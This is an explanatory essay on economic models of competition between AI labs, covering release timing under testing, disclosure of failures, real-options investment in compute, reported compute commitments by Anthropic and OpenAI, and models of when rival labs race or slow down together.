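Choi and colleagues add an identical second lab to their model of release and testing. As before, λ is the chance that a system is unsafe, L is the liability for a catastrophe, and β is the share of unsafe systems that a test catches. Each lab releases in the first period, or tests privately and then decides whether to release in the second. The correlation between the two risks is ρ, so both systems are safe with probability

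(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Labs that release in the same period split the market evenly, and each pays half the usual liability if its own system is unsafe. If only one lab releases early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market (a share k) after the other joins. An unsafe system leaves the market after one period.

Choi and colleagues compare the labs' choices with those that would maximize their joint profit. Competition can make both labs release early when they would earn more by waiting, which the paper calls a race to the bottom. It can also lead to too little early release, or cause no distortion.

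### When tests catch every unsafe system

In one example, the risk is 10 percent, the liability is 10, the correlation is 0.5 and the two periods have equal weight. A lab that releases early and alone expects to earn 0.9 in the first period and pay 1.0 in liability, for an expected loss of 0.1. If its rival also releases early, the lab gets half the market and its expected loss is 0.05.

The reward for releasing early comes in the second period, and only if both systems are safe, because otherwise the labs don't compete. That happens with probability 0.81 + 0.045, or 0.855. If the rival waits, releasing early raises the lab's later share from one half to k. If the rival releases early, it raises that share from 1 − k to one half. The gain is the same in both cases:

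0.855 × (k − 0.5).

Subtracting the first-period loss gives the lab's net gain from releasing early:

| Leader's later share (k) | Net gain if the rival waits | Net gain if the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.057 | −0.007 | Both wait |
| 60% | −0.014 | 0.036 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 65% | 0.028 | 0.078 | Both release early |

The outcome changes at shares of 55.8 and 61.7 percent, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' general result for perfect tests. Racing is the only outcome if the reward for being early exceeds the loss from releasing alone. If the reward is between half that loss and all of it, racing is one of two possible outcomes. When both labs race, each earns 0.05 less than if both had waited.

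At a share of 60 percent, a lab releases early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to "fear of missing out". The race depends on their assumption that a lab with half the market pays half the liability, which is reasonable for a flaw that harms users one by one. But a system that nobody can control might do the same damage with half as many users. If each lab had to pay the full 10, a lab that released alongside its rival would lose 0.55 in the first period instead of 0.05. Fear of missing out would then disappear, and even at a share of 65 percent only one lab would release early.

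Racing also occurs only in a narrow range of risks here. Below 9.1 percent, early release covers its costs, and the labs' joint profit is highest if both release early. With a share of 65 percent, the labs are certain to race at risks from 9.1 to 10.3 percent and may race at risks up to 11.4 percent, above which both wait.

A higher correlation makes a race more likely, because the labs are more likely to have safe systems at the same time and compete for the same customers. But the effect is small when the risk is this low. Even perfect correlation would lower the share at which racing becomes certain only from 61.7 to 61.1 percent.

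### When tests miss some unsafe systems

If tests are imperfect, a rival's release can provide information that the lab's own test doesn't. The incentive to wait for it is strongest when the risks are perfectly correlated, so that either both systems are safe or neither is. Suppose that is the case, tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and the leader keeps 60 percent of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these payoffs:

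| | Risk of 11.5% | Risk of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.310 each | 0.160 each |
| One releases early | 0.266 for the leader, 0.354 for the follower | −0.024 for the leader, 0.344 for the follower |
| Both wait | 0.191 each | 0.124 each |

When the risk is 11.5 percent, one lab releases early and the other waits. The follower earns more than the leader, even with only 40 percent of the market, because it never releases an unsafe system. The leader still does better than if both had waited.

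The model doesn't determine which lab leads. If neither knows what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each releases early with 63 percent probability. Both then release early 40 percent of the time, and neither does 14 percent.

When the risk is 14 percent, both labs wait. Each would earn more if both released early, but either lab would then prefer to wait and let the other take the risk.

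Whether competition causes too much early release or too little depends on the tests. With perfectly correlated risks and equally weighted periods, the formulas give a cutoff of

β = 1/√(2k).

If the leader keeps 60 percent of the market, a race to the bottom is possible only when tests catch more than 91 percent of unsafe systems. With worse tests, developers may instead release early too rarely. If the leader keeps 80 percent, the cutoff falls to 79 percent.

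A better test makes waiting more attractive to each lab, but it raises the joint value of waiting even more. So an early release that made sense when tests were poor can become a mistake for the two labs together.

Saying there is "too little" early release is also a judgment about the labs' profits. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe does enough damage to society, and later payoffs don't count for much more than earlier ones, it is best for society if neither lab releases early. In the example with a 14 percent risk, this is true even if the liability of 10 is only slightly below the level that would align the labs' interests with society's. If that level were 11, it would be best for society if both labs waited, as they do.

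### How the outcome changes in general

For imperfect tests and imperfectly correlated risks, Choi and colleagues solve only the case in which a catastrophe costs a lab one period's profit and the risk is above 50 percent. If the leader keeps 75 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur at risks between 50 and 60 percent, and too little early release at risks between 60 and 73 percent. Above 73 percent neither lab releases early, and neither should. Few labs would consider releasing a system with such high risks, so the direction of each effect matters more than the percentages:

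| What increases | Effect |
|---|---|
| Risk | The possible distortion changes from a race to too little early release, and then disappears |
| Leader's later share | The possible distortion changes from too little early release to a race if the risk is below two thirds, with no such change above that |
| Correlation | A race becomes more likely where races can occur, and too little early release generally becomes more likely where that can occur |
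| Test quality | Either distortion usually becomes more likely at first and then less likely |

These results assume that if both racing and waiting are equilibria, the labs choose the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause races in many more cases, even when the risks are unrelated. A lab can also have a reason to wait when the risks are unrelated, because it may have the market to itself if its rival releases an unsafe system and has to withdraw it.

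Nobody knows how strongly the safety risks of different labs' systems are correlated, but the systems' ordinary mistakes often coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. Frontier labs may therefore have more to learn from each other's releases than weaker developers do. But shared forecasting errors are quite different from a shared tendency to cause a catastrophe, so these figures can't be used as estimates of ρ.

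### What a rival's silence reveals

A lab can also learn from a rival that doesn't release. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms considering the same risky project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. Each firm tests it separately. Only a bad project can fail a test, and it eventually does. A firm that learns of a failure gives up. Only the first firm to invest can earn anything.

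Suppose two labs start with a 50 percent chance that the project is flawed, and each lab's tests would have found a flaw by now with a probability of 60 percent. A lab that has found nothing puts the chance of a flaw at 29 percent. It then has to interpret its rival's silence:

- If the rival always publishes failures, silence means its tests have found nothing either. The chance of a flaw falls to 14 percent.
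- If the rival hides failures and wasn't planning to release yet, silence says nothing, and the estimate stays at 29 percent.
- If the rival hides failures but would have released by now if it had found nothing, the project is certainly flawed.

Now suppose both labs hide failures and plan to release on the same day, and a coin toss decides who goes first if both try. A lab is more likely to win if its rival has found a flaw and quit, so winning raises its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 29 to 39 percent. This is a winner's curse, as when the winner of an auction is the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Each lab could avoid it by releasing slightly before the planned day, so no fixed date is stable. In equilibrium, the labs choose their dates at random.

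The winner's curse makes firms more cautious. In one of Bobtcheff and colleagues' numerical examples, a project costs 0.7, pays 1 if it is good, and has an even chance of being good. If a bad project fails tests at a rate of 0.8 a year, two firms that publish every failure invest after about six months, while two that hide failures wait almost 13 months.

Publishing failures doesn't reduce the number of bad investments. In this example, 43 percent of bad projects go ahead and the firms' expected profit is zero, whether or not they publish failures. Firms that publish failures learn faster, but the race makes them invest sooner, which cancels the benefit. If they could agree on when to invest instead of racing, publishing failures would raise their profits.

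Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that a regulator who worries more about failures than the firms do might prefer secrecy, because it delays investment. This is a weak argument for hiding safety problems. As many flawed projects go ahead with secrecy as without it, and the regulator gains only because harm that comes later counts for less.

Disclosure starts to affect profits when the firm that comes second also earns money. Suppose the project costs 0.6, and one of two firms publishes its failures 20 percentage points more often than the other. If a good project earns the firm that comes second less than 0.1, making both firms publish more lowers their combined profit, because the race already leaves little time for testing and more disclosure shortens it further. If second place earns more than 0.22, more disclosure always raises their combined profit. Between those values, some disclosure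 raises it but too much lowers it.

A firm also gains an advantage by hiding more of its failures than its rival does, because it learns more from the rival than the rival learns from it. Without a reward, neither firm would publish its failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy is best, one that leads firms to publish half of their failures on average. Their calculation includes only the firms' profits, so it can't determine how much AI labs should disclose when a flaw could harm the public.

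Some evidence suggests that firms learn from each other's failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite research by Krieger, who found that drug companies are more likely to abandon a project when a rival using similar technology quits, even though they have less reason to fear being beaten.

### What happens when a safety-focused lab waits

Choi and colleagues model identical labs, but their payoffs can also be used to work out how a commercial lab would respond if a safety-focused rival were certain to test first. With perfect tests, a 10 percent risk and a leader's share of 60 percent, the commercial lab would lose 0.014 by releasing early and alone, so it waits too. Because its rival is certain to test first, the commercial lab no longer has the fear of missing out that could otherwise have started a race.

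With weaker tests, the safety-focused lab's decision to wait can instead make the commercial lab willing to release first. In the example with perfectly correlated risks, an 11.5 percent risk and tests that catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, the commercial lab gains 0.075 by releasing early if the safety-focused lab waits, but would lose 0.044 if the safety-focused lab also released early. At this risk, the commercial lab would wait too only if tests caught more than about 83 percent of unsafe systems.

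The safety-focused lab then learns whether its own system is safe, but the public faces an 11.5 percent chance of disaster. If both labs had waited and tested privately, the chance that at least one of them released an unsafe system would have been 5 percent. The safety-focused lab still earns 0.163 more than if both had waited. If it also loses something in any disaster, whichever lab causes it, that gain disappears once the loss exceeds about 2.5. The public wouldn't be safer if the safety-focused lab released first, because its system has either the same flaw as its rival's or no flaw.

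The labs could do better by sharing their test results. If their tests miss flaws independently, both would miss a shared flaw only one time in sixteen, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.7 percent. Each lab would earn 0.407 by waiting, more than either the leader or the follower earns when one releases early, so the commercial lab would no longer want to release first. The benefit would be smaller if the labs used similar tests that missed the same flaws.

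Sharing also requires each lab to believe the other's results. A lab whose tests found no flaw could claim to have found one, scare off its rival and have the market to itself. Bobtcheff and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that firms can hide a failure but can't invent one. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines what happens when a lab can exaggerate. The rival may dismiss even a genuine warning as a tactic, and a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the danger for itself.

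## Investing in compute and research before the outcome is known

A lab can test a system before deciding when to release it, but it has to order a data center before the models it will train there exist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. According to Fortune's (2026) account of his remarks, a data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a lab buying compute has to guess what its customers will want when the data center opens.

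The lab also can't get most of the money back. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. When a payment is irreversible and the return is uncertain, a firm can gain by waiting for more information, and this gain is called the option value of waiting.

In an example from Pindyck, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now earns an expected $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it earns $850 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth $386 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

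The $86 difference doesn't depend on how good the good outcome is. If the price could rise to $300 instead of $150, both plans would gain the same amount, because the firm owns a factory in the good case either way. The firm waits only because it might be stuck with a factory when widgets sell for $50. So the chance of an enormous payoff from AI gives a lab without rivals no reason to order a data center this year instead of next. It might give a lab with a rival a reason, because that lab could lose the payoff by waiting.

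### How long a lone firm should wait

Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* made the continuous version of this problem standard. McDonald and Siegel had solved it in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). The symbols are:

- V is what the finished project would be worth today.
- I is its cost, which the firm can't recover.
- ρ is the discount rate.
- α is the rate at which V is expected to grow, which must be lower than ρ.
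- σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year.
- V* is the threshold, the value of V at which the firm invests.

The firm gains V* − I when V first reaches the threshold, but it doesn't know when that will happen. If V changes by random percentages from moment to moment, the average discount factor for the wait is (V/V*)^β, where β is the positive solution of

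½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ.

The plan is therefore worth (V/V*)^β × (V* − I) today. Raising the threshold by 1 percent lowers the discount factor by about β percent and raises the gain by about V*/(V* − I) percent. At the best threshold these two effects are equal, which gives

V* = βI/(β − 1).

With a discount rate of 10 percent and expected growth of 2 percent, the results are:

| Volatility (σ) | β | Value at which the firm invests, as a multiple of cost |
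|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2.24 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 1.55 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 1.31 | 4.20 |

Even without uncertainty, the firm in this example waits until the project is worth 1.25 times its cost rather than investing as soon as the value exceeds the cost, because the value is growing and the cost isn't. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects, so uncertainty can have a large effect.

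A lab can't put its revenue growth into the formula. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 and $10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. If the value of waiting grew that fast forever, a firm would never invest. Anthropic also needed compute to earn that revenue, so it couldn't have grown as much without investing.

Long construction times also affect when a lab should invest, because a lab that waits for good news then needs another year or two to build before it can benefit. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* finds that uncertainty delays investment when construction is quick. When construction is slow enough, a moderate increase in uncertainty brings investment forward, and only a larger one delays it.

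Tan points out that models of this kind limit a firm's loss to the money it invested. That makes them a poor guide to releasing a dangerous system. They are a better guide to buying a data center, because it endangers nobody until a lab trains or runs a dangerous model in it.

### Adding a rival

Weeds (2002), *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms that can each pay to start research toward the same patent. Once a firm starts, it has a fixed chance of success each year, and the first to succeed gets the patent, leaving the other with nothing. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably.

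Suppose research costs 100 and succeeds at a rate of 10 percent a year, with the same discount and growth rates as before. A lone project would break even once the patent was worth 180. Weeds's formulas then give the patent values at which firms invest:

| Volatility | Lone firm | Leader in a race | Follower in a race | Both, if they wait together | Is waiting together an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
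| 20% | 326 | 206 | 409 | 507 | No |
| 40% | 505 | 265 | 560 | 785 | No |
| 60% | 756 | 348 | 756 | 1,177 | Yes |

At a volatility of 40 percent, a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth 325 more than the break-even value. The leader in a race would wait until it was worth only 85 more, so the threat of preemption cuts the margin by about three quarters. If research succeeded almost immediately, the leader would invest as soon as the patent covered its cost, and the option value would disappear.

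At 60 percent, the firms can also wait together until the patent is worth 1,177, well above the value at which a lone firm would invest. Each holds back because investing would start the race. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away. When the patent is worth 300, waiting together is worth 53 to each firm, and racing is worth 41.

With these numbers, the firms can both wait once volatility reaches just under 50 percent. Weeds finds that joint waiting becomes more likely when volatility or the discount rate rises, or when research takes longer to succeed. But racing is still an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, so the firms have to trust each other to wait.

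Two firms that wait together start research too late and then do too much of it at once. If they cooperated fully, one would start earlier and the other later, which would be better for them jointly.

Huisman and Kort reach similar conclusions in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999). In some markets firms race, in others they invest together, and in others they race when uncertainty is low but do better by investing together when it is high. Huisman and Kort also find that a firm in a race may invest even if the project's net present value is negative. Similarly, the established firm in Katz and Shapiro's example pays 50 for an innovation that adds 20 to its current profits, because losing the race would cost it more.

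*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) shows that more uncertainty can bring the first investment forward, rather than delaying it, when firms compete to be first and also affect each other's returns. In one of its examples, two shops on the same street compete for customers but also attract more of them to the street. Labs probably benefit less from each other's data centers, especially if they are bidding for the same chips.

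### When waiting breaks down

Steg works out how long firms can delay the first investment. In every equilibrium, at least one firm must invest immediately once any further delay would hurt a firm that had the exclusive right to invest first and so faced no risk of preemption. The threat of preemption can force an investment well before then.

Firms can avoid this only if a rival's investment would take something from them. Two firms entering a new market have no existing sales to lose, so they can't sustain a late joint date once each would gain by going first. Firms may be able to sustain one if each already has a business that the other's investment would damage. The firms in Weeds's model earn nothing before they invest, but a firm that waits could lose the patent to a rival that has already started research.

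This suggests that labs with large revenues may find it easier to hold back together than labs without customers. A new lab with little to lose would weaken that restraint.

Steg also finds that a fall in demand can set off a race. When demand is very high, a rival would follow any investment immediately, so the first firm to invest would have little time alone in the market. If demand drops to a middling level, the rival would wait for a while before following, so both firms may want to invest first. A firm with lower costs can anticipate this race and invest while demand is still high, much earlier than it would without the threat. This happens only if the firm has an existing business that makes it reluctant to invest. In that case, weaker demand for AI wouldn't necessarily pause investment.

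In Steg and Thijssen's model, two coffee shops may each wait for the other to pay to switch to a new franchise. While they wait, each shop switches at a rate equal to the yearly cost of waiting divided by how much more following is worth than leading. If waiting costs 1 a year and following is worth 5 more, the rate is 20 percent a year. If following is worth only 1 more, the rate is 100 percent a year, so a shop would wait one year on average if the other never switched.

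When profits are unpredictable, firms that are each waiting for the other to invest first can end up racing to invest. This would not happen in a predictable market, because one firm would invest before the advantage of following disappeared. In Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, a waiting game can also turn into a race when firms receive news about whether a project is profitable.

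### Compute as a commitment

Buying compute can also change what a rival expects. According to *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value*, the idea that irreversible investments influence competitors is well established in economics and game theory.

Suppose a rival is considering a crash program to train a much stronger model. If nobody responds, the rival gains 60 and the lab loses business worth 60. The lab could respond with its own program, which would win back 50 but cost 40 for compute and 20 for everything else. Responding would leave the lab 10 worse off than not responding, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

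If the lab has already paid for the compute and has no other use for it, responding costs only 20 more and recovers 50, so the threat to respond is now credible. If the rival would lose 10 in a race, the rival drops its program. The lab has spent 40 on compute that sits idle, but it has avoided a loss of 60.

But idle capacity also makes racing cheaper for its owner. If the rival had also bought compute in advance, reducing the remaining cost of its program by 20, it would gain 10 from a race instead of losing 10. It would then go ahead with its program, and the lab would respond. Purchases meant to deter a race can therefore cause one when both labs make them.

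The commitment is also weaker if the compute has other uses. If the lab could rent it out for 40, using it in a race would mean giving up that rent. Responding would again cost 60 in total, so the threat to respond would again not be credible. A lab whose customers are waiting for more capacity is in much the same position.

### What the labs have bought

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The first year's payments are about five times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the start of 2026, which The Decoder puts at $14 billion.

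OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. In September, Parekh (2026) in *AI* put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. These totals may not cover the same kinds of contract as the later filing, so the difference between $517 billion and $900.9 billion doesn't measure two months of growth.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter of the November total, are conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic also buys short-term compute, which costs more, when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. These purchases came to $5.0 billion in a single quarter.

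Amodei has said that buying too much compute could bankrupt Anthropic. In his example, the company orders $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027, expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold a year. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year instead, or reaching the forecast a year late, would also bankrupt it. Fortune reports that Amodei would rather risk having too little compute. The Decoder reports that he also suggested OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks it is taking, though as a competitor he isn't a neutral judge.

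Nine months later, Amodei told CNBC that it is difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic needs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

Buying too little compute also has drawbacks. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Anthropic's Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. The figures were 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. The survey doesn't show how many of these companies moved to a competitor.

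### A safety-focused lab with bills to pay

To stay at the frontier, a safety-focused lab has to buy compute on this scale, and it needs revenue to pay for that compute. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*.

A lab owes a fixed bill whether it releases a system early or waits, so even a large bill is a reason to release early only if the lab might run out of money while waiting. Suppose again that releasing today is worth 100 to a lab, that releasing in six months is worth about 122 if no rival releases first, and that the lab owes 40 during those six months. It can wait if it has 50 in cash, but if it has 30 and nobody will lend to it, it has to release now, even with no rival.

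Patience reports that Anthropic's listing raised about $81.3 billion, more than the compute payments due over the following year. The payments then grow, averaging about $117 billion a year if the total through 2030 includes the first year's payments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments are fixed even though its customers can leave at any time.

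A lab that wants to be able to postpone a release therefore has a reason to keep more cash or pay extra for contracts it can end. But the supplier may be able to end those contracts too. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allow either side to withdraw with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it.

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that businesses and governments tend to be more cautious customers than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks. A lab that pays for its compute by selling to cautious customers has a commercial reason to be careful, but it still has to decide how much of that compute to use for safety.

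### Preemption or high expected demand?

A lab with no rivals would also spend heavily if it expected enough customers, so enormous spending alone does not show that labs are racing. Suppose demand for a lab's compute is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 500 units. Each unit costs 1 and brings in 2 if customers use it. The lab should buy 300 units, the point at which the last unit has an even chance of being used.

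Now suppose that customers the lab turns away go to a rival, which costs the lab another 2 in future business for each missing unit. Each unit that gets used is now worth 4, so the lab should buy until the chance of using the last unit falls to one in four, which happens at 400 units. The preemption incentive accounts for the additional 100. But a lab with no rival would also buy 400 if it expected demand between 200 and 600, so an outsider who sees only the purchase can't tell the two labs apart.

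Strong demand could explain both the usage limits on Claude and the expensive short-term compute without preemption, although Anthropic may be paying extra partly because it fears losing those customers to a rival. Amodei's refusal to order $1 trillion of compute suggests that the risk of overbuying still restrains at least one lab. OpenAI's larger total in September could reflect a higher forecast, a greater fear of coming second, or more tolerance for risk.

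Access to money probably doesn't determine these totals. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The totals are therefore some evidence of what the labs want, though not of why they want it.

If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be a quarter of the forecast after two years. That is a larger shortfall than is typical at a volatility of 60 percent, the level at which the two firms in Weeds's model could wait together. The labs are buying compute anyway. They may not trust each other to wait, or they may simply have customers who want more compute now, unlike the firms in the model.

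Better evidence of preemption would be a lab responding to a rival when its own demand hadn't changed. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic can give notice to end the first of its SpaceX agreements. If its demand slowed and it kept the capacity only because its rivals were keeping theirs, that would be a clearer sign of preemption than the size of any contract.

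## Whether rivals can slow down together

A lab can't easily undo a commitment to a data center, but it can slow development, watch what its rival does, and speed up again. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

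Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, which models a race where a lab that stops can never resume. Their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 amid public calls for a slower pace, instead lets labs change speed at any time. In this second model, the labs care only about profit and no government intervenes.

### Capability, safety and profit

Each of two labs has a capability, A, and at every moment chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which neither lab can change. A lab that moves along the threshold at speed g is pacing.

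There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster happens at a yearly rate called the hazard, which never falls as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster ends both labs' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the labs' existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Until then, lab i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

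A lab's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Both labs discount at a rate r greater than α − β.

Take a discount rate of 0.10 and a safety speed of 0.5. Let α be 0.10 and β be 0.05, so that profits grow by 5 percent a year if both labs race and by 2.5 percent if both pace. Suppose also that the hazard, h, is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the labs start level on the threshold, joint pacing is worth

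1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.075,

or 13.3 times a lab's current yearly profit. Joint racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/(0.05 + h).

Both labs prefer joint pacing once the hazard, h, exceeds 0.025 a year, or about one chance in forty.

### Why preferring to pace is not enough

Suppose the hazard is 0.03 and each lab has to fix its speed forever. A lab's payoffs are then:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
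|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| Lab races | 18.2 | 12.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so joint pacing is not an equilibrium, although both labs prefer it to joint racing.

Joint pacing can become an equilibrium if the labs respond to each other. If each lab paces as long as the other does and races forever once either starts racing, a lab that starts racing gets a payoff of 12.5 instead of 18.2, so it keeps pacing. The threat to race forever is credible at this hazard because racing is the best reply to a rival that will always race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard is low enough for the threat to be credible, permanent joint pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much to each lab as joint racing. Their proof assumes that each lab sees the other's speed immediately.

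Even then, joint racing is also an equilibrium. A lab that expects its rival to race regardless gets a payoff of 7.7 by pacing and 12.5 by racing, so two labs that both want to slow down can keep racing because neither expects the other to slow down in return.

### Letting the follower catch up

Labs rarely have equal capabilities. In this model the more capable lab is the leader, and under the pacing strategy the follower races until it has caught up. The follower has no reason to hold back before then, because progress below the frontier raises its profit and adds no danger.

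The leading developer can either race to keep its lead or slow down enough for safety work to keep up, which means giving up the lead. It may choose to slow down because the follower won't do the same until the two are level.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead worth half a year of full-speed work, and the hazard is 0.03. If the leader paces, the follower closes the gap at half speed and catches up in a year. The leader's profit stays flat during that year because the follower's progress cancels the benefit of the leader's. After that, both labs pace. This plan is worth 13.0 times the leader's current profit, compared with 12.5 times for racing forever.

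With a two-year lead, the follower would need four years to catch up, and waiting would be worth only 12.2, so the leader would race. The largest lead it would give up is about 1.4 years at a hazard of 0.03 and 5.5 years at 0.04. Labs can therefore slow down more easily when the gap between them is small.

Labs that put off slowing down can reach a point where neither wants to. Two evenly matched labs above the threshold both pause if safety will catch up soon enough, which means within about 1.2 years at a hazard of 0.03. If safety will take longer, the pacing strategy has them race forever, because the longer pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the hazard throughout.

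The assumption that a follower adds no danger is convenient but doubtful. If a system slightly behind the frontier were nearly as dangerous as the leader's, letting a second lab catch up would add to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture in *Racing to Ruin* that, in that case, a lab that stopped first might encourage its rival to race for longer by making the race less dangerous.

### How much danger it takes

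Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which the labs' speeds depend only on their capabilities and the safety threshold, not on how they got there. The answer depends on two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α**, both the racing strategy and the pacing strategy are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and the racing strategy is not.

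In the example the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05:

| Hazard, per year | Value of joint racing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 10% | Racing |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 26% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 33% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 45% | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the growth each lab loses when both slow to the speed of safety. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader loses when it slows and its rival doesn't. Between the two cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile if both labs do it but not if only one does. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a lab, the wider the range in which two labs can end up racing even though both would rather slow down together.

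Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs because labs then give up less growth by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.02, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03. The model assumes this progress takes no resources, but in practice a lab has to take people and compute from other work to achieve it.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The proof requires that the hazard not rise at an increasing rate. In the example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.23 percentage points with each year of racing has an effective hazard of 0.025. More patient labs have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

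These results are weaker when a lab's speed can depend on everything that has happened so far. A low hazard then forces the labs to race from a level start only if the discount rate plus the effective hazard also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that threshold is 0.25, and their sum is at most 0.125. Permanent joint pacing is still impossible below the lower cutoff, but the labs might find another alternative to racing.

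Cooperation between labs can also be dangerous. If the hazard is constant between the two cutoffs, and the hazard and discount rate add up to less than α, both labs can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing.

At a high hazard, a lab won't follow a strategy of always racing, because once it leads it can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. But two labs that are exactly level may still race, because if one slows down alone, the frontier moves just as fast. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date across all subgame-perfect equilibria from a level start, but only if the discount rate exceeds α and safety moves at more than half of full speed. The example falls just short of both conditions.

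### Why the danger no longer cancels

Tan finds that the size of a shared disaster does not affect a lab's choice between leading and following. The disaster's size also cancels out here if neither lab is ahead and the rival will race whatever happens.

Suppose the hazard is 0.02, and a disaster would cost each lab ten times its current yearly profit on top of its lost business. This extra damage grows by 5 percent a year. Against a rival that always races, it lowers the value of racing from 14.3 to 11.4 and the value of pacing from 8.3 to 5.5. Both values fall by about 2.9, so the lab races however large the damage is.

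But if the rival paces when the lab does, there is no disaster, so pacing is worth 13.3 regardless of the extra damage. Racing would be worth 14.3 without that damage, but the damage lowers its value enough that the labs prefer pacing. The size of the disaster matters again because the labs can avoid it by pacing together.

The difference arises because Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate whatever the lab does, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the rival's speed can depend on the lab's.

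In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, yet the hazard still leads both labs to stop if each can see the other do so, so the freedom to resume later isn't what makes the difference. Suppose a lab's own progress again raises its profit by 10 percent a year, while the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and grows by about 22 percent each year (a continuous rate of 0.2). Both labs stop after 8.0 years, when the hazard reaches 10 percent a year, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will also prefer to stop.

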